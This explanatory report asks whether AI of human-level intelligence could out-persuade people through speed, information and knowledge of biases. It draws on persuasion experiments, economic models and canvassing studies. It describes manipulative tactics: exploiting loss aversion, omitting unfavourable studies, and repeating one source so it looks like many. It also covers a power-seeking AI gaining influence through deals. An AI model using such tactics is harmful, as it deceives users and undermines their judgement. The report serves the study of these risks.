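# AI Manipulation of People When Intelligence Is Equal: The Weight of Time, Information and Knowledge of Biases

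## The question and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it by conversing in text, answering objections and arguing for whatever position their operator chooses. In typed conversation, the best of them are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

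The question is whether an AI that reasons no better than people could still out-persuade them if it wrote faster, prepared longer, knew more and had absorbed a great deal of research on how human judgement fails. Much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns machines far more intelligent than people. But on 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion" well before AI surpassed people in general intelligence, and that the results might be very strange. He did not define the term in the post, which Tadepalli (2026) reproduces in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reserves it for persuasion clearly better than that of the best humans on several important dimensions, and counts Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk among those humans. By that standard,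 out-persuading people in typed conversation covers one dimension, and Tadepalli finds little sign of comparable influence outside experiments.

### One listener, two advocates

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars, and one resident is undecided. She joins a text chat with a person who argues for the closure and an AI that argues against it. The two reason equally well on problems new to both. She asks what happened to the shops in other towns that tried this. The AI answers within a second, with figures from six towns. The person remembers one study, half remembers another, and needs ten minutes to find either. The AI can also draw on psychology research. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so its answer dwells on the parking spaces the town would lose.

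Researchers call the advocates persuaders and the resident the target. The AI competes with the other advocate to shift her view further. It also has to deal with the resident herself, who can doubt what she reads, look things up, ask her brother or close the window.

The AI can beat its human rival without persuading the resident. If the AI shifts her opinion by two points on a hundred-point scale and the rival shifts it by one, the AI has doubled its rival's score, but her vote is probably the same. The rival has to quickly find something convincing to say, while the resident only has to stay unconvinced, which takes no research or speed. An advantage over the rival may therefore not help the AI persuade her. Once the AI writes faster than she reads, for example, extra speed gains it nothing. An AI could also lose to a brilliant human advocate and still persuade many people.

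Experiments seldom have an AI and a human argue against each other in front of the person both want to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each target either an AI or a human to talk to, so their result compares two separate sets of conversations. A live human opponent might catch a false figure or might fail to keep up with the AI, but this design cannot show which would happen.

### Time, information and knowledge of biases

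AI's most visible advantage is reply speed. Speed and message length determine throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, which should matter most when the conversation is short and a rival is also typing. Humans can more easily make up a gap in preparation, because an advocate with a month's notice can read the traffic studies and a campaign team can split the reading. Hours of contact are harder to match. No canvasser can talk with the same resident every evening for a year while doing the same with thousands of others, although her husband or a close friend spends more time with her than any chatbot does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give long contact as one reason to treat conversational AI as a new kind of risk, because it allows influence to proceed in steps too small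 to notice. They add that a system in conversation can adjust its approach after every reply.

The AI's information may concern the topic, the resident herself, or facts she cannot check. A well-briefed rival can match the AI's knowledge of one topic, but not of every topic the resident might raise. Knowledge of the resident, such as her age, her job and what she wrote last week, allows personalisation, the fitting of a message to facts known or guessed about her. A neighbour of twenty years may be better at this than the AI. When the resident cannot check a fact, the rival's knowledge matters only if the rival is present to object. The relevant gap is between the AI and the resident, and the AI can exploit it with false claims as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their targets were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

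Knowledge of biases can amount to no more than textbook psychology, which a human rival can also learn. Knowing which of two framings moved people in a trial, and by how much, is more useful, because many plausible tactics do little. The advantage hardest for a human to copy is training on what has worked. A developer with thousands of conversations, each labelled with how far the target's opinion moved, could use them to train a finished model further (post-training) so that it favours the kinds of reply that moved people most. The model might then have a skill that nobody has put into words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts with outcomes attached could be used to train persuasion models.

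### What equal intelligence can mean

An AI and a person are rarely equal at every task. Researchers call models "jagged" because they far exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a test of visual puzzles. The mean of the two scores is about half a standard deviation above people, but the model wasn't level with them on either task. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both. The results also depend on which people the model is compared with, since mathematics competitors are better at mathematics than the general public.

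Some definitions of intelligence already include the advantages in question. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted components, including general knowledge and speed. Each component's score is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so an AI can earn full marks for knowledge, learn a thousand times more, and still have the same total score as a person. Without the cap, an AI that exceeded a person in knowledge and speed could have the same total only if it were worse at something else, perhaps reasoning.

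*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundaries of intelligence differently. It puts knowledge of the world under memory, and it leaves response speed outside its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. It also lists persuasion as a social skill. Under that definition, an AI that matched people on every item would have to match them at persuasion too, which would settle this report's question before any evidence was considered.

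The question therefore needs a narrow reading. Intelligence parity is the assumption that the AI draws inferences, plans and handles unfamiliar problems about as well as the human it is compared with. The two may still differ in knowledge, speed and practice. Parity with a rival persuader and parity with the person being persuaded are separate assumptions, because a champion debater and an undecided resident may not be equally intelligent. The comparison also depends on tools, since a human advocate with a search engine is a different opponent from one without. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people in such comparisons the same tools as the AI.

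Even the narrow reading is hard to test, because knowledge can substitute for reasoning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and argues that a developer with unlimited training data can give a system skill at a task without intelligence in this sense. When a person plays chess well, observers can fairly infer general ability, because the person had to learn the game. They cannot infer the same about a machine that acquired the skill in another way. Similarly, an AI may produce a sharp rebuttal about parking by reasoning or by retrieving somebody else's reasoning, and the resident reads the same words in both cases. Psychologists separate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the stock of learned knowledge and skill. But how new a problem is depends on what the solver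 already knows, and few arguments about a subject will be new to a model that has read most of what people have published on it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish it from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and call both "persuasion". In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) instead uses the word only for giving reasons and treats manipulation as something different.

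Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or putting pressure on them. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. But people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, even though neither is hidden.

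The parking argument shows why the distinction is hard to draw. The spaces are real, and the resident may have good reason to care about them. But if the AI dwells on them because people weigh losses more heavily than gains, it is also exploiting a bias. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

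Most experiments count any change of mind, whatever caused it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, observe that earlier work mostly studied persuasion or deception. They set out to test for manipulation, but they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant's shift may come from honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. They count the cues separately to study the manipulation itself. Without such a count, a large effect is evidence that the AI changed minds, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to manipulation. This distinction matters most for knowledge of biases, because that advantage leads most directly to manipulation.

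### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking participants to rate their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, once before the conversation and again afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such items each time. Because people's answers drift a little between ratings, some participants have a control conversation on an unrelated subject. Researchers subtract the control group's change from the change among the other participants to get the effect in percentage points.

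A computer randomly decides who talks to whom. If participants chose their own partners, people with loosely held opinions might choose the AI more often, which would make it look more persuasive than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

Suppose a study uses 600 residents and the claim that the street should stay open to cars. A computer assigns 200 of them to an AI that argues for the claim, 200 to a person who also argues for it, and 200 to a chat about gardening. These numbers are invented.

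| Conversation | Mean before | Mean after | Change | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 40 | 52 | +12 | 11 points |
| Human persuader | 40 | 47 | +7 | 6 points |
| Control chat | 40 | 41 | +1 | none, by definition |

The AI's effect on its targets is 11 points and the human persuader's is 6, so the AI's advantage over the human is 5 points. Reporters easily confuse the AI's effect with its advantage.

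Chance could produce part of that 5-point gap, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated experiments. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 1.1 to 8.9. It excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error doubles to 4 and the interval runs from about −2.8 to 12.8, so the human may have been the better persuader. Published analyses usually make the same comparison more precisely by fitting a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting rating and for the issue.

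An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed across people. An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that a fifth of the group moved 55 and the rest didn't move, which would affect a vote very differently.

Researchers who can choose among many outcomes and subgroups after seeing the data will usually find something impressive in one of them. Preregistration guards against this by requiring them to file their hypotheses and main analyses beforehand, so readers can see which tests they planned.

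Participants' ratings may still differ from what they believe. Someone who has just heard a case for one side can guess which answer would please the researchers. The control group, which chats about gardening, gets no such hint, so subtracting its result does not remove this error. Some researchers also ask for actions. After collecting ratings, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for a commitment in principle and one that involved money. A second survey months later can show whether a new opinion has lasted.

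Effects from different studies are also hard to compare when the control groups differ. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one side, so the measured effect was only what the AI added to the effect of the cards. The same AI would probably look more persuasive if the control group had instead had a chat about an unrelated topic.

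## What theory says about persuasion between equals

Suppose nobody in the main street dispute is cleverer than anybody else. The case for thinking that the AI could still get its way runs like this:

1. How far a persuader moves a target depends partly on reasoning, but also on how much the persuader can say, what it knows and how well it understands the target's weaknesses.
2. An AI that reasons only as well as a person can have more of those other advantages.
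3. The target's own reasoning, even if it is as good as the AI's, does not cancel them.
4. Nobody else, such as a rival persuader or a friend, cancels them on the target's behalf.
5. Intelligence parity would therefore not protect people from AI persuasion.

Few people would deny that knowledge and speed help a persuader, or that an AI can have more of both than the person it is persuading. The most disputable part of the argument is the claim that nothing cancels these advantages. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, using models in which everyone reasons perfectly. These models are a hard test for a persuasion tactic because no real person reasons that well, so intelligence alone is no defence against a tactic that works in them.

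### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

The best-known model is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing the chance is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. He must then report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

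With no investigation she acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. With a perfect investigation she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can double that figure. He picks an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns it with probability x for an innocent one. When the judge reads "guilty", her belief becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7x is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor sets x to 3/7, the highest value that still gets a conviction. The report comes back "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60, although she knows 70 are innocent.

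She reasons correctly from the evidence. When she convicts, guilt is as likely as innocence, and when she acquits, she is certain of innocence. But she gets no more verdicts right than if she had heard no evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from it. Acquitting everyone would have given her 70 correct verdicts in 100, and the prosecutor's investigation also gives her 70: the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits.

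No other design would give the prosecutor more than a 0.6 chance of conviction. A Bayesian judge cannot expect evidence to shift her belief in a known direction, because she would already have shifted it. Her belief after the report, averaged over all possible reports, must therefore equal her starting belief, the prior. Call the prior p, the threshold belief she needs to convict t, and the chance that she convicts q. Her belief is at least t when she convicts and at least zero when she acquits, so the average is at least q × t. Since the average equals p, q × t cannot exceed p, and the prosecutor's highest possible chance of conviction is p/t. The next table keeps the prior at 0.3 and raises the threshold.

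| Belief the judge needs | Highest chance of conviction | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Innocent share of those convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 3 in 7 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 in 7 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1 in 21 | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the prosecutor's skill helps him very little. He gets a third of defendants convicted, compared with 30% if he had simply found out the truth. The judge reasons perfectly in every row, so her protection comes from how much evidence she demands before acting. But this standard also makes her reject sound advice that leaves her belief at 0.8.

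Most of the AI's advantages are useless against this judge, because she has no biases to exploit and absorbs everything at once, so speed doesn't help. The prosecutor gains only by controlling what she learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that he gains at least as much in this model as he would in any other way the two could communicate. The limit on his gain therefore applies to every persuader who faces a listener like her, however fluent or well read. A well-informed AI might get closer to that limit than a badly informed human would, because the prosecutor's design works only if he has some way to tell the guilty from the innocent.

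The prosecutor also benefits from the verdict being yes-or-no. Bad news does not hurt him, since the judge was going to acquit anyway, while good news can lead her to convict. If he cared instead about how strongly she believed in the defendant's guilt, with every point of belief worth the same to him, he would gain nothing on average. Likewise, suppose an experiment had many listeners like the judge, with well-calibrated opinions about many factual claims, and each heard a persuader argue a randomly chosen side. Their average rating on a 0–100 scale would not move towards the persuader's side. If real people do move that way, they are probably not treating one-sided evidence as the judge would.

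Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the result once he has it. American law partly enforces this, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies also have to submit trial designs before they collect data. A chatbot arguing about parking has no such duty, so it can look at the figures from six towns and mention only four.

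### How far suspicion protects a listener

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, studied a speaker who must tell the truth but may leave things out. For example, an AI might have a study of what happened to shops in a similar town, with a result that is excellent, good, poor or terrible for its side of the argument. It can show the study or keep quiet, but it cannot forge one. An AI with an excellent result shows the study. The resident knows this, so she takes silence to mean that the result is good at best. An AI with a good result then loses by keeping quiet, because she will group it with the poor and terrible ones, so it shows its study too. The same reasoning applies to a poor result. Only a terrible result stays hidden, and the resident can infer it from the silence, so the AI gains nothing from its private knowledge.

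This works if she can verify what the AI shows her and knows that it has a study to show. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the AI has the study, an even chance that the truth is favourable, and that the AI shows only favourable results. If it shows her nothing, three cases are equally likely: it has no study and the truth is favourable, it has no study and the truth is unfavourable, or it has an unfavourable study. Her belief that the truth is favourable therefore falls only from a half to a third, whereas seeing an unfavourable study would have taken it to zero.

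An AI's omission of a study might be harder to excuse than a human advocate's. The advocate can plausibly say that he never came across the study, which is a poor excuse for a system trained on much of the published literature. But the resident is unlikely to notice that a study is missing if she has never heard of it. She also can't rely on verification if she has trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the targets did in the 2026 trial against expert persuaders.

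Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed "cheap talk", where the listener can verify nothing and the speaker can send any message without effort or penalty, whatever he knows. Suppose the right share of parking to keep lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows this share. The resident wants to choose exactly that share, but the AI wants her to choose b more. If she believed its figures, it would add b to them. She would then subtract b, so it would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

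A vaguer message can survive. Say the AI reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at a. On hearing "low" she picks the middle of the low range, a/2, and on hearing "high" she picks (1 + a)/2. The AI will report honestly only if it is indifferent between the two when the true value sits exactly on the boundary. The share it wants there, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

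a + b = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the boundary falls at 0.3 and she learns something. If b is 0.25 or more, there is no boundary above zero, and nothing the AI says can change her choice, however much more it knows than she does.

But she needs to know b, or at least suspect that it is large. A prosecutor's interest is obvious from his job. A chatbot may argue against closing the street because a car park operator is paying for the chatbot, or because she asked it for the best objections, and the text could be identical in both cases. If she mistakes a paid advocate for a neutral adviser, she doesn't discount its claims at all, and being clever doesn't help her much because she lacks a fact about the speaker.

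### When a rival can answer

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extended their model to several persuaders, each of whom can run his own tests. Suppose the courtroom example also has a defence lawyer. The prosecutor's "guilty" report leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5. The defence lawyer then wants another test, because a perfect one would free half of the people the judge is about to convict. The prosecutor wants more tests whenever the judge's belief is above zero but too low to convict. Both stop only when she is certain. She then convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and nobody else, so competition removes everything the prosecutor gained by designing the tests.

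The general result is a little weaker. More competition, whether from adding persuaders, breaking up collusion between them or setting their interests further apart, never makes the outcome less informative. When persuaders have directly opposed interests, all the information is revealed, provided their payoffs are nonlinear enough in the listener's belief, as they are near the point where her verdict would change. These results hold because a persuader can always add to what the listener knows but cannot remove what a rival has already told her.

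All this assumes that every persuader can run any test, free of charge, including tests that build on a rival's. A human advocate facing an AI may not be able to. If he cannot find the shop figures before the resident logs off, the resident is left with what the AI selected, even if the advocate is as intelligent as the AI.

Two persuaders may also be too few to bring out all the information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models persuaders who compete for one listener's business by revealing how good their own proposals are. Each reveals more as rivals join, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In a laboratory experiment with human participants, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) found that adding a second persuader increased the total information revealed and left the listener better off. The persuaders did not reveal everything,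 although the theory had predicted that they would.

### What volume adds

These models assume perfect reasoners with unlimited time, so none of them accounts for how quickly each side can present information. Yet *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, June version) traces the AI's advantage to deploying more information faster.

A simple example with made-up numbers suggests how making more arguments might help a persuader. Suppose each argument's appeal to the resident is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and she responds only to the most appealing argument she hears. If a human has time for 12 arguments, the best one will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If an AI makes 37, its best one will average about 2.1.

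With 37 arguments instead of 12, the AI's best argument is on average half a standard deviation stronger. Tripling the number again, to 111, adds only about 0.4 more, and the gains keep shrinking. A human whose arguments were on average half a standard deviation better could match the AI with 12. He could also match it by drafting 37 in advance and bringing the best 12, if he could identify them.

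The result depends heavily on how the resident weighs arguments. If she judges a case by the average quality of its arguments, 37 are no better than 12, and may be worse if the AI pads its case with weak ones. If she adds up everything that sounds like a point in favour, volume helps far more than the illustration suggests. The result also requires the draws to be independent, which 37 versions of one argument would not be.

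That last condition makes a much more powerful use of volume possible. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study a listener who reasons correctly except that she treats every source as independent. They cite experiments in which people make this mistake. The demanding judge from earlier convicts at a 0.9 probability of guilt, and one report from the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted. Now the prosecutor calls ten witnesses who have all read the same file and always agree. Each says "guilty" for every guilty defendant and with probability x for an innocent one. The judge knows how reliable each witness is but thinks they reached their views separately.

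The judge's starting odds of guilt are 3 to 7, and to convict she needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 21 times higher. A single witness must raise the odds by the full factor of 21, so x can be at most 1/21. With ten witnesses who seem independent, each needs to raise the odds by a factor of only 1.36, the tenth root of 21, so x can be as high as about 0.74. The judge then convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.74, or about 0.82, rather than at most one third, although no witness was less reliable than she believed.

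Levy and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with enough sources, the persuader can lead this listener to almost any belief, even the opposite of the truth. In their example, two states of the world are equally likely, and the persuader wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident in the wrong one. With one source, he succeeds a third of the time. With three sources, each right two-thirds of the time, he can arrange for all three to be right half the time and for exactly one to be right the other half. When two are wrong, the listener goes with the majority and becomes two-thirds confident in a falsehood, so the persuader succeeds half the time. With ten sources he succeeds two-thirds of the time, and his success rate approaches 100% as the number of sources grows.

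In the three-source case, a listener who understood the arrangement would never be wrong, because she would know to believe the sources when they all agreed and to reject the majority view when they split two to one. The deceived listener calculates as well as anyone but has one false belief about where the evidence came from. Levy and colleagues call the model a worst case, because the persuader commits to the whole design, has as many sources as he likes, and faces someone who never suspects that the sources are connected.

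An ordinary advocate, who wants the same conclusion whatever the truth is, doesn't need such an elaborate scheme and can rely on simple repetition. The resident may count the AI's figures from six towns as six pieces of evidence even if they all come from one consultant's spreadsheet. An AI can repeat a claim in fresh wording each time with little effort. It needs speed, a stock of facts and knowledge of one bias, but it doesn't need to reason better than the resident.

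A rival could warn her about the spreadsheet, but rivalry alone does not prevent manipulation. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, Levy and colleagues modelled competing political campaigns. In their model, the campaigns could still manipulate voters who understood how informative each message was on its own, and competition increased polarisation at the extremes.

### Persuading people by offering them good deals

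In the cases so far, the persuader wants something that the listener might be better off refusing. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion instead proposes something good for the listener, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. This also avoids Crawford and Sobel's discount, because a persuader who can choose what to propose can pick proposals that serve both sides' interests.

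There may be few such proposals between two people, but a persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them, much as a financial market maker stands between buyers and sellers and keeps a small margin. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, the future president, when he led the Democrats in the US Senate. The post carried almost no formal power, and its two previous holders had both lost their Senate seats. Senators got committee places largely by seniority, and often did not much want the ones they got. Johnson treated all 203 places as possible swaps. He also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, but they got what they wanted through him and knew that future favours depended on keeping him happy.

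Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to play this role on a far larger scale, but his example doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Johnson's advantages were his position, his persistence and what he knew about the other senators. The returns from this kind of knowledge also diminish more slowly than the returns from extra arguments. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs who might make a deal, and among 1,000 there are 499,500. An AI that talked with all of them could look for deals that one person couldn't have enough conversations to find. Most of those pairs will have nothing to trade, and people may not tell a chatbot what they want.

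By this report's definition, Johnson's method need not involve manipulation, since each senator could inspect the offer and was right to accept it. Binder still thinks it is dangerous. Everyone who deals with a power-seeking AI may gain from the deal and still wish the AI had less power. Anyone who refuses loses the whole benefit and barely slows the AI down, because others will accept. Even perfectly rational people could therefore give an AI more power than they want it to have, through deals that benefit each of them.

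Competition should limit how much any one AI can extract. If several AIs offer to arrange the same swap, they will have to accept smaller margins, as market makers do, and a person might use her own AI to compare the offers. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even. An AI that finds slightly better deals earns money and influence, which help it find still better ones, and a small lead might grow until one system has most of the market. That depends on how much an extra customer improves the next deal, which Binder does not estimate.

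### Better than the best humans, without tricks

Linch goes further than Binder in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026). He thinks AI can become significantly more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future, although his October estimate placed present systems within the human range. He does not expect a string of words to seize control of a mind as malicious code seizes a computer, and he does not think an AI would need impossibly good arguments. His earlier yardstick was Bill Clinton, and he now adds Zhou Enlai for diplomacy and Sam Altman for corporate manoeuvring.

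Those people relied on ordinary means. Linch's long list of such means includes lies, emotional pressure, true facts selected to mislead, and experiments chosen for their likely effect, like those of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Another item on the list, changing what people expect others to do, would work even on perfect reasoners. Suppose that each general in an army will join a coup only if he thinks the others will. The coup will succeed if they all expect it to succeed and fail if they all expect it to fail. Either expectation is rational, because it would prove correct, so whoever shapes what the generals expect of one another can decide the outcome. The ceiling in the courtroom example does not apply here, because the coup's prospects depend on what the generals believe, whereas the defendant was guilty or innocent before anybody spoke.

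Linch does not assume that the AI and its target are equally intelligent. An AI that reasoned no better than Zhou Enlai would need some other advantage over him, such as more practice, better information about the other side or the ability to hold a thousand negotiations at once. That seems possible, but the models don't show how large the advantage would be. Linch has also become less confident that superhuman persuasion will come before AI research is fully automated. If it comes afterwards, the persuaders may well be more intelligent than their targets, and the case of equal intelligence will no longer be the one that matters.

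In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are far less gullible than they think other people are, which would make them harder to manipulate. He reasons from evolution that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have stopped listening and human communication would have collapsed. Listeners must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who is competent and whose interests differ from their own. When they cannot tell whether to accept a claim, they tend to keep their existing view. Mercier points to propaganda and political campaigns, which he thinks mostly fail to change minds and succeed chiefly with people who already agreed.

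If Mercier is right, real people resemble the sceptical listeners of the disclosure and cheap-talk models more than the judge who takes ten witnesses for ten opinions. But their vigilance protects them less against a well-informed AI than it seems to, because vigilant listeners are supposed to accept good arguments from competent sources. Otherwise they could learn nothing from others. An AI with more good arguments than its rival should therefore persuade them more. Mercier and Binder could both be right, since each expects people to respond to real reasons and real benefits.

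They are harder to reconcile with an AI that leads people against their own interests. The filters rely on the speaker's track record, the speaker's visible motives and how well a claim fits what the listener already knows. An unfamiliar chatbot reveals little about its track record or motives, and the resident has little to check its claims against on a subject she knows nothing about. Mercier would expect her to keep her opinion, but in Levy and colleagues' account, a listener who understands each source perfectly and misses only the connection between them would change her opinion.

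*Risks from AI persuasion* accepts an evolutionary argument like Mercier's, but only for short encounters with people the listener has no reason to trust. It suggests that friends and partners probably have much more influence, and that persuaders have been limited by the number of hours they can spend with each person. On that view, an AI could shift opinions on a large scale without superhuman skill if people spent a lot of time with it. Vigilance could even help the AI, because someone who has had a year of sound advice from it has good evidence that it is reliable, and will reasonably check its next answer less carefully.

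## What extra time, information and psychology buy human persuaders

Human persuaders are, on average, about as intelligent as the people they try to persuade, but some have more time, better information or a good grasp of psychology. Hundreds of experiments help to estimate the effects of these advantages. Most measure how much a persuader can influence a target, and few show which of two persuaders would win.

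### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers who went door to door in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked each voter to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and then to consider how a transgender person's experience might resemble it. A control group heard about recycling instead. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, the conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer", more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted for at least three months. After six weeks, the researchers showed both groups an attack advert against a law protecting transgender people. Support for the law fell in both, but the gap between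 them remained, and the advert's effect had gone by the three-month survey.

The journal *Science* had retracted an earlier article about canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation, so repeating the result mattered more than usual. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. It gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 is 2 points.

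| Conversation | Average length (minutes) | Effect (standard deviations) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | about 10 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigration, arguments and personal stories | 11 | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigration, arguments only | 5 | 0.02, may be zero | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 10.5 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 1 month |
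| Transgender people, by phone | 6.6 | 0.04 | 1 month |

These small but real effects are averages across everyone who answered the door or the phone, including people who soon ended the conversation. After the full immigration conversation, voters strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29% in the control group. The effect lasted through the 2018 midterm campaign, when Donald Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants.

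The full immigration conversation worked, but the short version, which contained the same talking points, had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman credit the stories and the canvassers' refusal to judge what voters told them. The extra minutes alone may not explain the difference. In the next experiment, 10.5-minute conversations did no better than 7.7-minute ones, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference. Time probably helped by letting canvassers do more than present arguments.

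Preparation may have mattered too. The groups behind the immigration experiment spent about two months preparing, including six weeks testing scripts on voters outside the study. For example, they replaced a question about a time the voter had shown someone compassion with one about a time someone had shown the voter compassion.

A conversation can also move people away from the persuader's position. Panagopoulos and Krasno (2026) found that canvassing against campaign finance reform may have strengthened voters' support for reform.

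### Weeks of contact

A romance or investment fraud can involve far more contact than a doorstep conversation, with the fraudster writing to the victim every day for weeks before mentioning money. Nobody can run a randomised trial of such frauds, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys, and it does not suggest that victims are simply less clever than other people. In *Do You Love Me?* (2018), the psychologist Monica Whitty found that victims of romance fraud tended to be well-educated, middle-aged women, and more impulsive than non-victims.

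Reasoning ability, as distinct from education, does seem to matter in old age. James, Boyle and Bennett (2014) questioned 639 older Americans without dementia. Those with lower cognitive function gave answers that suggested they were more susceptible to scams. The questionnaire covered habits and attitudes, so it does not show who would have lost money.

Fraudsters also choose whom to spend weeks on. Suppose one of them writes to 10,000 people, gets 100 replies and takes money from five. Only those five cases reach the police, so weeks of contact look irresistible, even though 95 of the people who replied lost nothing and 9,900 never replied. Successful frauds against clever people are good evidence that intelligence does not make a person safe, but we can learn little from them about how weeks of contact would affect somebody chosen at random.

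### Money and facts in election campaigns

American election campaigns can buy more voter contact and research than almost any other persuader. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own studies. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They guessed from the earlier experiments alone that contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. After adding their own studies, they estimated that phone calls and doorstep conversations in the last two months before the election shift the vote by 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

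The canvassers in the new studies worked for Working America, an organisation skilled at canvassing. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, its conversations raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio in late summer 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. That effect had disappeared by election day, and conversations held closer to the election had no effect even at first.

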